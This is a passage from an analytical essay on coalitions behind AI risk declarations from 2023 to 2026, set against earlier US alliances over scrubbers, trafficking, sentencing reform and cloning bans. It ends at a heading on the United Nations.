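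The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, gives a reason for policy but names no action and nobody who must act. "Mitigating" could mean a treaty, a pause or more research. "Extinction from AI" covers both a system that escapes control and a person who uses one to make a weapon. This broad wording let Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, sign beside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists. Signing did not oblige anyone to change course. When protesters marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, they asked for a pause from companies whose chief executives or co-founders had signed.

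The Center for AI Safety, however, wanted its statement only to open up discussion and show how many experts took AI's most severe risks seriously. It explained in the preface that people found these risks difficult to raise. Fewer people would probably have signed if the statement had proposed a specific remedy. The statement also gave only one reason for concern, so it offered nothing to people who thought that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned misinformation and malicious use, but the sentence that people signed did not include them.

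### One demand and a list of reasons

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the superintelligence statement to 22 October 2025. The statement came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had also published the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

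The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes its demand in one sentence that gives no reasons. In a copy of the statement, the reasons appear in a context paragraph above that sentence. The paragraph lists economic obsolescence; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security risks; and "even potential human extinction". A trade unionist can sign because of the first concern and an extinction researcher because of the last, without either having to endorse the other's worry.

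The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collected comments from some signatories, who disagree about what they signed as well as why. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, and thought this was what technology companies meant by "superintelligence". His complaint is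 largely about consumer products, which the definition of superintelligence in the context paragraph would not cover.

These people can support the same statement largely because of its condition for lifting the ban. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he can read the text as a route to building it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who called smarter-than-human machines immoral and completely unnecessary, can sign expecting that the conditions will never be met. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), whose author signed because of the risk of extinction, is closer to Bengio's position and would allow development once the risk of everyone dying was very low.

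The two conditions also protect different partners. If scientists agreed that a superintelligent system was safe but it would put most people out of work, the first condition would be met, but unions could still campaign to deny it public support. With only a safety condition, they would have no say at that point. But nobody has specified how to measure either condition. Public buy-in might mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a good opinion poll, and "broad scientific consensus" depends on which scientists count. The sentence is still incomplete as a policy demand because it also leaves out who would impose the prohibition.

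### A long list of demands

The Pro-Human AI Declaration began as a meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for The Verge, puts attendance at about 90 and places the meeting early in the month, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated 26–28 January. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, invited the guests, none of whom knew who else was coming until they entered the room. The institute's page for the meeting lists people from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, parents' groups, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and PauseAI US.

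The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Altman and Elon Musk had supported an earlier set of principles from the institute in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tended to take over such discussions because of their size and funding. Dwidar likewise found that richer organisations have more power over a coalition's decisions, but that finding also applies to the institute, which chose the guests, wrote the preamble and, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, ran an $8 million advertising campaign at the time of the launch. The industry was excluded only from the drafting. Mustafa Suleyman, who had signed the 2023 statement as head of Inflection AI, is now one of the declaration's most prominent signatories.

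Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, opened the meeting by asking for actionable progress and a declaration by the end, as Richardson recounts in *Keep the Future Human*. The participants discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, how it would affect human dignity, and whether it would erode freedom and privacy. These questions closely match three of the declaration's five themes. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly people agreed. At least 94 per cent of attendees approved each position in the final text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped draft the declaration.

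That figure shows how much common ground the guests had, but the institute had picked them, and a text that needs near-unanimous support tends to leave out whatever divides people. Allen told Nguyen that the group had quickly agreed that lethal autonomous weapons should not run on AI alone. The published principles include a ban on AI systems designed to be able to control weapons of mass destruction, but no principle specifically covers other weapons. None covers collective bargaining either.

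The current version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five themes: human control over AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of human experience, personal agency and freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. Newspapers counted 34 principles, probably because the page for the meeting lists one on honesty about capabilities twice.

A long list gives each partner something it particularly wants. Parents get a rule against exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Churches get a principle that AI should not replace faith communities, and civil libertarians get rights over personal data. Researchers worried about human extinction get off-switches, a ban on systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and a clause on superintelligence. But every partner also has to accept the other items, and the list does not show which items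 each partner would fight for. In a negotiation over a bill, a union might give up the off-switch to keep a rule on liability, and a safety group might do the reverse.

The principles also differ in how specific they are. A legislator could start drafting a bill from the principle that chatbots "must undergo pre-deployment testing" for known harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, or from the one that executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties. But the principle that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly" would fit a tax, a wage subsidy or no new law at all, and AI companies would probably not object to it.

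The preamble presents a choice between a "race to replace" humans and a path on which AI tools amplify human abilities. It lists prosperity, national security, privacy, democracy, childhood, family and faith among the things at stake. The word "extinction" is absent from the declaration, although the preamble mentions a fringe that wants to replace humanity. The omission may have been tactical. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Extinction was the whole argument in 2023, the last item on a list in 2025, and not mentioned in 2026. But the 2023 text had a different organiser, so the sequence doesn't show one organisation steadily changing its message.

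The institute also signed the preamble alone, so that the allies did not have to adopt its account of the harm. In its copy of the text, signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a separate statement that supported the spirit of the principles and affirmed the five themes by name, but did not endorse the individual clauses. It added eight demands of its own, starting with stronger labor rights and collective bargaining, and argued that work is essential to human dignity. A supplement like this lets a partner join without hiding its differences, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the Tech Institute wants superintelligence prohibited.

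With such loose terms, the declaration has attracted signatures from 908 individuals and 313 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Weingarten saw it as a way to start pressing legislators, who could ignore a teachers' union more easily than an alliance of several unions, religious groups and some conservatives.

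Signing the declaration committed people to much less than sharing an organisation would have. In March 2026, a group called Humans First held a meeting in a New York church hall that was meant to put party politics aside. Allen represented the MAGA conservatives, and one organiser was Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. The page for the New Orleans meeting lists both men. Exactly a month after the New York meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, Humans First announced that it was becoming an organisation of "grassroots conservatives".

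### When a bill has to define superintelligence

One objection to this careful wording is that it only postpones the argument, because a bill must eventually define what it bans. "Superintelligence" is an easy term to test this on, because the Future of Life Institute and its staff have described it in at least three ways. Two hypothetical AI systems can be compared on a list of 100 cognitive tasks. System A is better than every human at 60 of them. System B is far better than every human at all 100, but cannot do physical work.

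| Description of superintelligence | Where it appears | Is A banned? | Is B banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Hardin | Yes | Yes |
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Yes |
| Can replace every human job | Tegmark, in TAG24 | No | No |

So three descriptions from one organisation would produce three different laws. Tegmark was speaking to a reporter, but if his wording became law, a company's lawyers could use it to the company's advantage.

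A ban on development is also hard to word because officials would have to decide whether it covers a system before anyone has finished building it. They would need something they can measure in advance, such as the computing power a company uses for training. A safety researcher might accept a limit on computing power, set well below the level at which control could fail. The same limit would do little for a union if smaller models could already replace its members, and it might do nothing for parents worried about chatbots now on the market. The partners would therefore want different definitions of what is banned. Opponents could then satisfy one partner alone, for example by accepting a definition that protects certain jobs but still allows the most advanced research.

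The objection is largely right about this term. The superintelligence clause is an agreement on an abstraction, and Sunstein himself advises people who disagree about abstractions to move to particulars. Postponement might still help if the campaign gave partners time to build trust and commit money and staff, which would make them harder to divide later, but agreeing with the spirit of a document commits them to very little of that.

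The objection is weaker when applied to the conditions for ending the ban. Bengio and Moore would need to resolve their disagreement only if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, which may take decades or never happen. The 2025 text required a consensus that development "will be done" safely, while the declaration requires one that it "can be done" safely. Read literally, the newer version is easier to satisfy, because a safe method could exist that companies do not use. Allies can leave the conditions for ending a ban unsettled for years, but they need to know what they are banning when the bill is introduced. They also need to agree that the ban should be conditional, and Sanders wanted a permanent one when he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026.

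The objection mostly fails for the chatbot tests. A bill would have to define a chatbot and set a standard for passing, and people would argue about both, but a parent, a pastor and a safety researcher have no obvious reason to take different sides. A vague term is dangerous to a coalition when the partners' different reasons lead them to read it differently. Allies could check for this before signing by asking each partner to apply the term to a few imaginary cases, like systems A and B. If the answers split according to the partners' reasons, the allies have found the boundary that Stix and Maas warned would otherwise stay hidden.

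## Which earlier alliances held, and at what price?

Three American alliances held together long enough to get a shared text into federal law: environmentalists and coal producers in 1977, feminists and evangelicals in 2000, and fiscal conservatives and civil-rights groups in 2018. But each law left some decisions open, and the officials who later made those decisions often favored one partner's reasons over another's.

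### Scrubbers and high-sulfur coal

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, a gas that contributes to respiratory illness. In December 1971, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule limiting large new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. A utility could comply by burning low-sulfur coal, much of which lies in the West, or by installing a scrubber, which sprays a slurry of lime or limestone into the exhaust to turn the sulfur dioxide into sludge. Scrubbers were expensive, so the rule gave utilities a reason to buy western coal. That threatened the owners and miners of high-sulfur coal in Appalachia and the Midwest.

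Environmentalists wanted scrubbers for a different reason. Huge new plants in the Southwest could burn local low-sulfur coal and meet the limit with no controls, in places where the air was still clean. In 1976 the Sierra Club and two chapters of the Navajo Tribe petitioned the EPA to make new plants remove 90 per cent of their sulfur dioxide.

Eastern coal producers saw that this would help them, because if every new plant needed a scrubber anyway, an eastern utility would have little reason to pay to ship coal across the country. The producers stopped campaigning for weaker standards and backed the scrubber, abandoning their usual allies, the utilities, which would have to pay for it. The Sierra Club's lawyer, Joseph Brecher, in turn took up the producers' argument, which was unusual for an environmental group. He objected to the 1971 rule partly because cheap western coal was making eastern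 high-sulfur coal hard to sell.

Their common text was a clause requiring "a percentage reduction in the emissions" compared with burning untreated fuel. It did not mention eastern coal. According to *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on how the EPA applied the clause, House and Senate negotiators added it only after each chamber had passed its own bill. Their report let the EPA vary the percentage by fuel type, as long as this did not undermine other aims, such as "maximizing the use of locally available fuel". Congress accepted the package on 4 August 1977, and President Carter signed it three days later.

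Congress had not chosen the percentage or decided whether to keep the old ceiling of 1.2 pounds. By early 1979, some EPA officials favoured a ceiling of 0.55 pounds. The table applies the rules to three example coals.

| Sulfur dioxide from the untreated coal, in pounds per million Btu | Removal needed under the 1971 rule | Removal needed under the final 1979 rule | Removal needed under a 0.55-pound ceiling |
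|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (western, low-sulfur) | None | 70% | 45% |
| 4 (medium) | 70% | About 85% | 86% |
| 8 (eastern, high-sulfur) | 85% | 90% | 93% |

The difference between 90 and 93 per cent was critical for eastern coal. Some utilities told the court that they could not achieve even 90 per cent, so a ceiling of 0.55 pounds could have shut the dirtiest coal out of new plants. Environmentalists wanted the lower ceiling, but their allies in the coal industry opposed it. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, the National Coal Association took its case to the EPA and other officials. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Carter joined the discussions. The EPA kept the ceiling at 1.2 pounds. It acknowledged that utilities had the technology to meet a stricter limit, but thought that imposing one would badly disrupt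 the coal market.

The final rule required 90 per cent removal, or as little as 70 per cent if a plant's emissions fell below 0.6 pounds. The Sierra Club sued to get 90 per cent everywhere. The Environmental Defense Fund sued for a lower emissions ceiling, and the National Coal Association entered the case to defend the one in the rule. The court upheld the whole rule in April 1981. The alliance had lasted through the vote in Congress, but within two years of that vote the partners were fighting over what they had won. Environmentalists got controls on every new plant, even in the West, but not the lower ceiling, while the coal producers protected their market.

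The best-known critics of this bargain are Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, then at Yale Law School, who expanded a 1980 article into the book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). They argued that the bargain would make the public pay tens of billions of dollars for goals that other methods could reach sooner and more cheaply. Their preferred example, according to Brady's 1982 review of the book, was washing coal before burning it. This removes 20 to 40 per cent of the sulfur at much lower cost than full scrubbing, but the politics of the bill kept that option from being seriously considered.

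Ackerman and Hassler also thought the rule would make the air worse in some crowded regions. Reason's *Political Pollution* explains that the strict standards applied only to new plants, which scrubbers made expensive to build. Utilities would therefore run their old, dirtier plants for longer, and total emissions in those regions could rise.

Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former one, challenged these claims in 1981 in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, a reply written in their private capacity. They pointed out that Ackerman and Hassler's figures came from the 1978 draft rule, which would have required more scrubbing of low-sulfur coal. The draft raised forecast emissions in the Midwest by 171,000 tons a year, but the final rule cut them by 186,000 tons. Forecast emissions in 1995 were 14 per cent lower nationally, and lower in every region, than if the 1971 rule had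 been kept. Washing coal was also not clearly cheaper than scrubbing it. Washing cost $200 to $2,800 per ton of sulfur dioxide removed, while scrubbing in the same regions cost $330 to $1,030.

This reply seriously weakens the claim that the rule made the air dirtier, but the forecast improvement in the Midwest depends on dry scrubbing, a cheaper technique that utilities were only starting to build. In the same forecasts, Midwestern emissions rose slightly if dry scrubbing cost as much as wet scrubbing. Smith had also managed one of the EPA studies he cited. The charge that the rule was expensive is harder to assess. Smith and Randle put its capital costs up to 2000 at $48 billion, compared with $40 billion under the 1971 rule. They also thought a simple low ceiling would have cost almost the same as the final rule and cut emissions by a similar amount, within the model's margin of error.

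These figures are all forecasts, but what happened to the old plants is partly on record. According to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke found that utilities ran those plants for decades longer than legislators had expected, and estimated the resulting deaths in the hundreds of thousands. That supports Ackerman and Hassler's account of the incentive. But Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, notes that Revesz and Lienke trace the problem to 1970, when Congress exempted existing plants from the national standards. The 1977 alliance probably made the problem worse by making new plants more expensive.

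### Trafficking and the dispute over prostitution

In 1999, evangelical groups began recruiting other religious groups and feminists to support a bill against sex trafficking. Christianity Today's *Alliance Targets Sex Trafficking* (1999) reports that the bill's sponsors were Christopher Smith, a New Jersey Republican, and Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat. Smith said that trafficking violated "the God-given dignity and integrity of each individual". Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, helped assemble the alliance. He had earlier brought Christian and Jewish leaders together behind a law on religious persecution.

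The feminists in the alliance wanted the government to prosecute pimps and traffickers but not the women they sold. They kept pressing for this even when it embarrassed the Clinton administration, which they generally supported. In Christianity Today's *‘Odd Couple’ Politics*, Horowitz called the coalition "somewhat vulnerable, but remarkably cohesive". Labor-rights and human-rights advocates also wanted a trafficking law, but they were concerned with forced work of any kind, including in sweatshops.

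These groups disagreed about what trafficking was. Barnhart's *Fighting Prostitution at the Expense of Slavery* describes two feminist camps. One holds that all prostitution is trafficking. The other defines trafficking by the methods an exploiter uses, whatever the work. If a gang forces a woman into a brothel, both camps would call her a victim of trafficking. The first camp would also count a woman who chooses to work there. The second would not, but it would count a man whose employer holds him on a farm by threats.

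The Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000 addressed this with two definitions. "Sex trafficking" meant recruiting, transporting or harboring a person for commercial sex, with or without coercion. "Severe forms of trafficking" covered forced labor, as well as commercial sex that involved force, fraud, coercion or someone under 18. The first camp therefore had its view of prostitution in the statute, but most of the legal consequences, such as help for victims, applied only to the severe forms, which followed the second camp's definition.

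The House passed the package containing the Act by 371 votes to 1 and the Senate by 95 to 0. Labor-rights advocates had won protection for people outside the sex industry. Evangelicals and anti-prostitution feminists had won a law that singled out the sex industry. NSWP, a network of sex workers' organisations, criticises this in *Contemporary anti-trafficking legislation in the United States* as a bias in how the Act treated different kinds of work. The anti-prostitution side's main concession was that the law did not make all prostitution a form of trafficking that federal officials had to punish.

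That side recovered much of the loss through funding rules. When Congress renewed the Act in 2003, it required organisations applying for trafficking grants to state that they did not promote, support or advocate the legalisation or practice of prostitution. In a law on AIDS funding the same year, Congress went further, requiring recipients to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. This requirement became known as the anti-prostitution pledge. In *Rescuing trafficking from ideological capture*, Chuang connects such restrictions, which also applied to government contractors, to the rise of "neo-abolitionists", who want to end prostitution altogether.

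This affected who could get federal money to help victims, but it didn't change the definition of a severe form of trafficking. A group might shelter farm workers who had escaped forced labor and also believe that legal prostitution would make women safer. Under the 2003 rule, it had to stop advocating legal prostitution or lose its chance of a trafficking grant, even if none of its clients had ever sold sex. One partner's reason for opposing trafficking thus became a condition for getting a federal grant to work on the problem. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not impose the ten-year-old AIDS pledge on American organisations, because it made them profess a belief in exchange for funding.

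The Act's supporters agreed that trafficking victims needed help, but they later split in Congress over which services federal contracts should cover. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops held a federal contract to serve trafficking victims and did not let its subcontractors use the money for abortion or contraception. In October 2011, under President Obama, the Department of Health and Human Services refused to renew the bishops' funding. Bewley (2014), in *A New Form of “Ideological Capture”*, recounts how the resulting fight over abortion contributed to the law's expiry later that year, even though it had near-universal support and Congress had renewed it three times without trouble. Congress restored it in 2013.

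### Opponents who want the same law

The sociologist Nancy Whittier has studied several other cases in which feminists and conservatives wanted similar laws on sexual violence. She thinks "coalition" is often the wrong word for them. *Rethinking Coalitions* (Whittier, 2014) describes anti-pornography feminists and conservatives in the 1980s as adversaries who collaborated. Feminists such as Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography subordinated women, while conservatives thought it was obscene and bad for families. In Indianapolis, a conservative Republican on the city council sponsored an ordinance based on MacKinnon's ideas, which let women sue the makers and sellers of pornography. The council passed it in 1984, but federal courts struck it down.

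Whittier's later book, *Frenemies*, extends the idea to groups that work toward related goals without being allies or opponents. Its other cases are policy on child sexual abuse and the Violence Against Women Act of 1994. These groups don't have to sign a common statement, share staff or defend each other's motives. They can testify for the same bill and still oppose each other on abortion. In the decision model, cooperation then has fewer drawbacks, because each group's supporters have less to object to. But each group also has less say over how the other presents the bill.

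According to Prof. Whittier of Smith College, feminists and conservatives found common ground on violence against women only after people had come to accept it as a criminal-justice issue. This was a drawback for feminists who saw such violence as a result of inequality between men and women. Conservatives could support more arrests and prosecutions without accepting that explanation, so these were the easiest remedies to agree on. The 1994 Violence Against Women Act passed as part of a large crime bill, and much of its money went to police, prosecutors and courts. It also funded women's refuges, which feminists wanted.

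The arrangement lasted about two decades. Congress renewed the law in 2000, 2005 and 2013, but let it expire in December 2018. Whittier said the following spring that the alliance was in flux and might be breaking down because Congress and the public had become so polarised. Groups that never built an organisation together have few ways to protect their cooperation when their parties turn against it.

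### Prisons, sentences and the First Step Act

For decades, Republicans competed to look tough on crime. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (2015) and their book *Prison Break* (2016), the political scientists Dagan and Teles explain why many changed their minds. Lower crime and tight state budgets helped, but Dagan and Teles think conservatives mainly needed to hear the case against mass incarceration from other conservatives. Activists with strong right-wing credentials presented prisons as another costly government programme that did not work. Evangelicals, including the Prison Fellowship ministry, argued that offenders could be redeemed. Liberal organisations helped but stayed in the background so the cause did not look left-wing.

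Texas became the model for the criminal-justice reform movement after its 2007 reforms. The Institute for Policy Innovation's conservative *Coalition Letter in Support of the First Step Act* credits Texas-style reforms with saving or avoiding $1.1 billion in costs since 2010. It adds that crime and imprisonment both fell in 35 states between 2008 and 2016. These figures do not show that the reforms reduced crime, but they gave Republicans a reason unrelated to racial justice to support them. Civil-rights groups objected to mass imprisonment, and particularly to its effects on Black Americans.

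In Congress, the partners first had to deal with a quarrel over criminal intent. Many federal offences do not specify what a defendant must have known or meant. In November 2015 the House Judiciary Committee approved a bill requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind where the law did not specify one. Libertarians and business-minded conservatives considered the bill part of the same fight against an overbearing government, and many defence lawyers agreed. The Obama administration and many Democrats thought it would protect executives whose companies polluted rivers or sold unsafe food.

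Both sides said they wanted to make criminal law fairer, but they had different defendants in mind. Bob Goodlatte, the committee's Republican chairman, said in early 2016 that a reform deal without the intent rule would not advance in the House. The main Senate bill, which shortened some sentences, did not contain the rule. It never reached a vote, partly because of this dispute and partly because some Republicans opposed any shortening of sentences. The law that eventually passed also left out the intent rule. The fiscal conservatives and libertarians gave up a provision that many of them cared about, and in return Democrats had one less reason to leave the coalition.

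A second dispute was about sentencing. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin reintroduced their sentencing bill in October 2017, but Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, opposed it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours shorter sentences, says the White House then brokered a bill to improve conditions in federal prisons, and this bill became the First Step Act. Republican leaders liked the bill partly because it contained no real sentencing reform.

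The First Step Act divided people who all wanted fewer prisoners. The Marshall Project's *Is the First Step Act Real Reform* (2018) lists Prison Fellowship and Families Against Mandatory Minimums (FAMM) among the bill's supporters. Kevin Ring, FAMM's president, understood why others were holding out for sentencing reform, but pointed out that Congress had passed nothing meaningful for prisoners in years. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 108 other organisations urged the House to reject the bill in *Vote “No” on The FIRST STEP Act* (2018). The House passed it on 22 May, by 360 votes to 59. Reason's *Prison Reform Bill Passes The House; Is Prison Reform Dead?* reported that the vote had openly divided a coalition that had worked together, at least in public, for several years.

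In the decision model's terms, the civil-rights groups had judged the compromise worth too little. They could not stop it in the House, but a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Grassley and Durbin also wanted changes to sentencing. A new version with several such changes appeared on 15 November. The ACLU and The Leadership Conference (2018) asked senators in a letter of 17 December to vote for the bill and against all amendments. The Senate passed it by 87 to 12 the next day, the House approved that version by 358 to 36, and President Trump signed it on 21 December.

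Holding out seems to have worked, although Grassley's insistence may have mattered as much as the letter of protest. The groups still settled for much less than they wanted. The Marshall Project's *What's Really in the First Step Act* (2018) expected the biggest immediate effect to be on nearly 2,600 prisoners convicted of crack cocaine offenses before 2010. Congress had narrowed the gap between penalties for crack and powder cocaine in 2010, and the new law let these earlier prisoners petition a judge for release under that change. Other changes did not apply to people already serving their sentences, including the reduction of a mandatory life term to 25 years for some repeat drug offenders.

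Conservatives and evangelicals got programmes meant to stop prisoners from reoffending, and prisoners who took part could earn credits toward moving out of prison earlier. To reassure members who worried about crime, the law excluded people convicted of any of dozens of listed offences from earning credits. It also made the use of credits depend on a risk score, which the Justice Department had to design. Civil-rights groups had warned that such scores could reproduce racial bias. The department's research arm later found that parts of the scoring system overestimated the risk that Black prisoners would reoffend.

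### What the partners left to officials

In all three cases, the partners agreed on a text but left open some decisions that would determine its effect. The Clean Air Act amendments left the EPA to choose numbers, the trafficking law left later Congresses and presidents to choose which organisations would deliver help, and the First Step Act left the Justice Department to decide how to measure risk. By then the partners no longer needed one another's votes, and access to the people in charge mattered more. The coal producers had Byrd, and the opponents of prostitution had sympathetic Republicans in the White House and Congress. A compromise could therefore become worth less to a group after the group had accepted it.

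Some of the burden fell on people who had no part in the bargain. Electricity customers paid for scrubbers. Organisations that worked with sex workers lost access to grants, and prisoners on the excluded list could not earn the credits that others could. Such burdens are convenient for a coalition because its members don't have to give anything up.

Partners can write more of the details into the bill, as the civil-rights groups did by refusing the first version of the First Step Act. This takes longer and the bill may fail, so Ring had reason to worry that prisoners would get nothing. Partners can also keep working together after the bill passes. The First Step Act authorised $75 million a year, but Congress still had to appropriate the money. R Street Institute's *Reform Groups Seek More First Step Act Funding* lists the groups that jointly asked for more funding, including the ACLU, the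 American Conservative Union, Prison Fellowship and the Leadership Conference, which had tried to defeat the bill in spring 2018.

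## What broke earlier alliances?

The alliances behind the scrubber, trafficking and sentencing laws quarrelled, but each got its law passed. Opponents of human cloning never got a ban passed, because they could not agree on how much cloning to prohibit. In the fight over NAFTA, several large environmental organisations accepted a deal and left the unions to oppose the treaty without them. In 2012 a construction union left an alliance with environmentalists because of a disagreement over an oil pipeline.

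### A cloning ban that almost everyone wanted

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose nucleus they had removed. A human embryo made this way could have two uses. A doctor might place it in a womb to produce a cloned child (reproductive cloning), or a scientist might take it apart after about five days for its stem cells, which researchers hoped would help treat diabetes, Parkinson's and other diseases (therapeutic or research cloning).

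Hardly anyone in American politics defended reproductive cloning, but people's views on research cloning depended on why they objected to cloning. The table is based mainly on National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002).

| Group | Main concern | Cloning to produce a child | Cloning embryos for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion opponents, such as the National Right to Life Committee | A human embryo deserves the same protection as any other human | Ban | Ban |
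| Left-of-center critics, such as the Center for Genetics and Society | Rich parents buying genetic advantages for their children | Ban | Moratorium |
| Patients' groups, scientists and biotech companies | Cures for disease | Accept a ban | Allow |

According to The Weekly Standard's *For a Total Ban on Human Cloning* (2001), a first attempt to ban human cloning failed in Congress in 1998 because members disagreed about whether the ban should cover research. The same dispute returned three years later. *Cloning*, a legislative history by the National Institutes of Health, lists twelve cloning bills from the Congress of 2001 and 2002. Seven would have banned only reproductive cloning, and five would have banned cloning for research as well.

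On 31 July 2001 the House of Representatives rejected a narrow ban on human cloning that would have allowed cloning for research, then passed a wide ban with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Beliefnet's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* (2001) reports that 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents voted for the wide ban. The House passed the wide ban again on 27 February 2003, and Human Life Action, an anti-abortion group, considered the result virtually the same after accounting for absences.

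| Vote or estimate | Wide ban (both kinds) | Narrow ban (reproductive only) |
|---|---|---|
| House, July 2001 | Passed, 265–162 | Failed, 178–249 |
| Senate, June 2002 (estimated support) | 42 senators | Nearly 60 senators |
| House, February 2003 | Passed, 241–155 | Failed, 174–231 |
| House, 2007 | No vote | Failed, 204–213 |

The Senate figures are the two sides' own estimates, taken from the Los Angeles Times article *Cloning Receives a Makeover*. Either bill needed 60 votes. The wide ban had seemed likely to become law, but patients' groups and biotech companies spent the first half of 2002 changing senators' minds. They replaced the word "cloning" with "somatic cell nuclear transfer." Michael J. Fox and Christopher Reeve testified against a total ban, and Hollywood producers whose children had diabetes helped win over Orrin Hatch, a conservative senator from Utah who opposed abortion.

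The two sides then disagreed about which bill the Senate should vote on first. If the wide ban came first and failed, its supporters would have to choose between the narrow ban and no ban, and the narrow ban would need only a few of their votes to reach 60. If the narrow ban came first, they could vote it down and then present their own bill as the last chance for any ban. Majority leader Tom Daschle, who supported research cloning, wanted the wide ban to go first. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reports that the wide ban's Republican sponsor, Sam Brownback, objected because he feared losing his supporters to the narrow ban. He offered to accept Daschle's order if senators could amend the narrow ban, but Daschle refused. The talks collapsed on 12 June 2002, and the Senate passed neither ban.

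Daschle's order might have got a narrow ban through the Senate, but the ban probably would not have become law, because the House had already rejected a narrow ban by 71 votes and President Bush supported the wide one.

Many abortion opponents thought a narrow ban would be worse than no law. It would let scientists create cloned embryos but forbid anyone to implant them, so the embryos would eventually be destroyed, and the law would seem to require this. In the decision model, the compromise had a negative value for these groups, so no increase in the chance of winning could justify accepting it. When the House, by then under Democratic control, voted on a narrow ban in 2007, 182 Republicans opposed it and only 14 supported it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the procedure its sponsors used, but it got less than half the vote.

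### Progressives who signed for the wide ban

The wide ban also attracted support from the left. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, collected 68 signatures for a statement reproduced in The Nation's *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*. The signatories, who included Naomi Klein and Norman Mailer, acknowledged they might differ on "reproductive issues" but agreed that nobody should clone a human embryo for research or to produce a baby. They also objected to a market in women's eggs, patents on embryos and commercial eugenics. In the 2001 House vote, 21 members with largely pro-choice voting records had backed the wide ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*.

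Abortion opponents saw how useful left-wing allies could be. The National Right to Life Committee played down its own role so that left-wing groups could approach liberal Democrats. Richard Doerflinger, of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, told National Journal that these groups brought a way of arguing that "does not rely on the pro-life argument". But most of the organised groups on the left wanted only a moratorium on research cloning, while the bill proposed a permanent ban.

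Several people who had signed Rifkin's statement soon regretted it. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, which favours research cloning, quotes the historian Howard Zinn admitting he "didn't really know the issues". Michael Lerner, editor of the magazine Tikkun, said he had endorsed more than he believed. He and two other signatories moved to the Center for Genetics and Society's milder petition, which asked for a moratorium on research cloning, but it also lost supporters. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew because "right to lifers" had used the petition for their own purposes and changed its political meaning. Michael Walzer, editor of Dissent, thought it had brought its signatories too close to Brownback.

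Some signatories regretted signing Rifkin's statement because they had not read it carefully, even though its first sentence says that it would prohibit cloning for "medical experimentation". Gans's complaint is more serious, because he objected to what his allies did with the text after he signed. The National Right to Life Committee ran advertisements to press two Democratic senators, and in them it cited the support of environmental and women's health organisations. A coalition that wants to keep such partners could agree in advance on how members may use one another's names.

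### The same dispute at the United Nations

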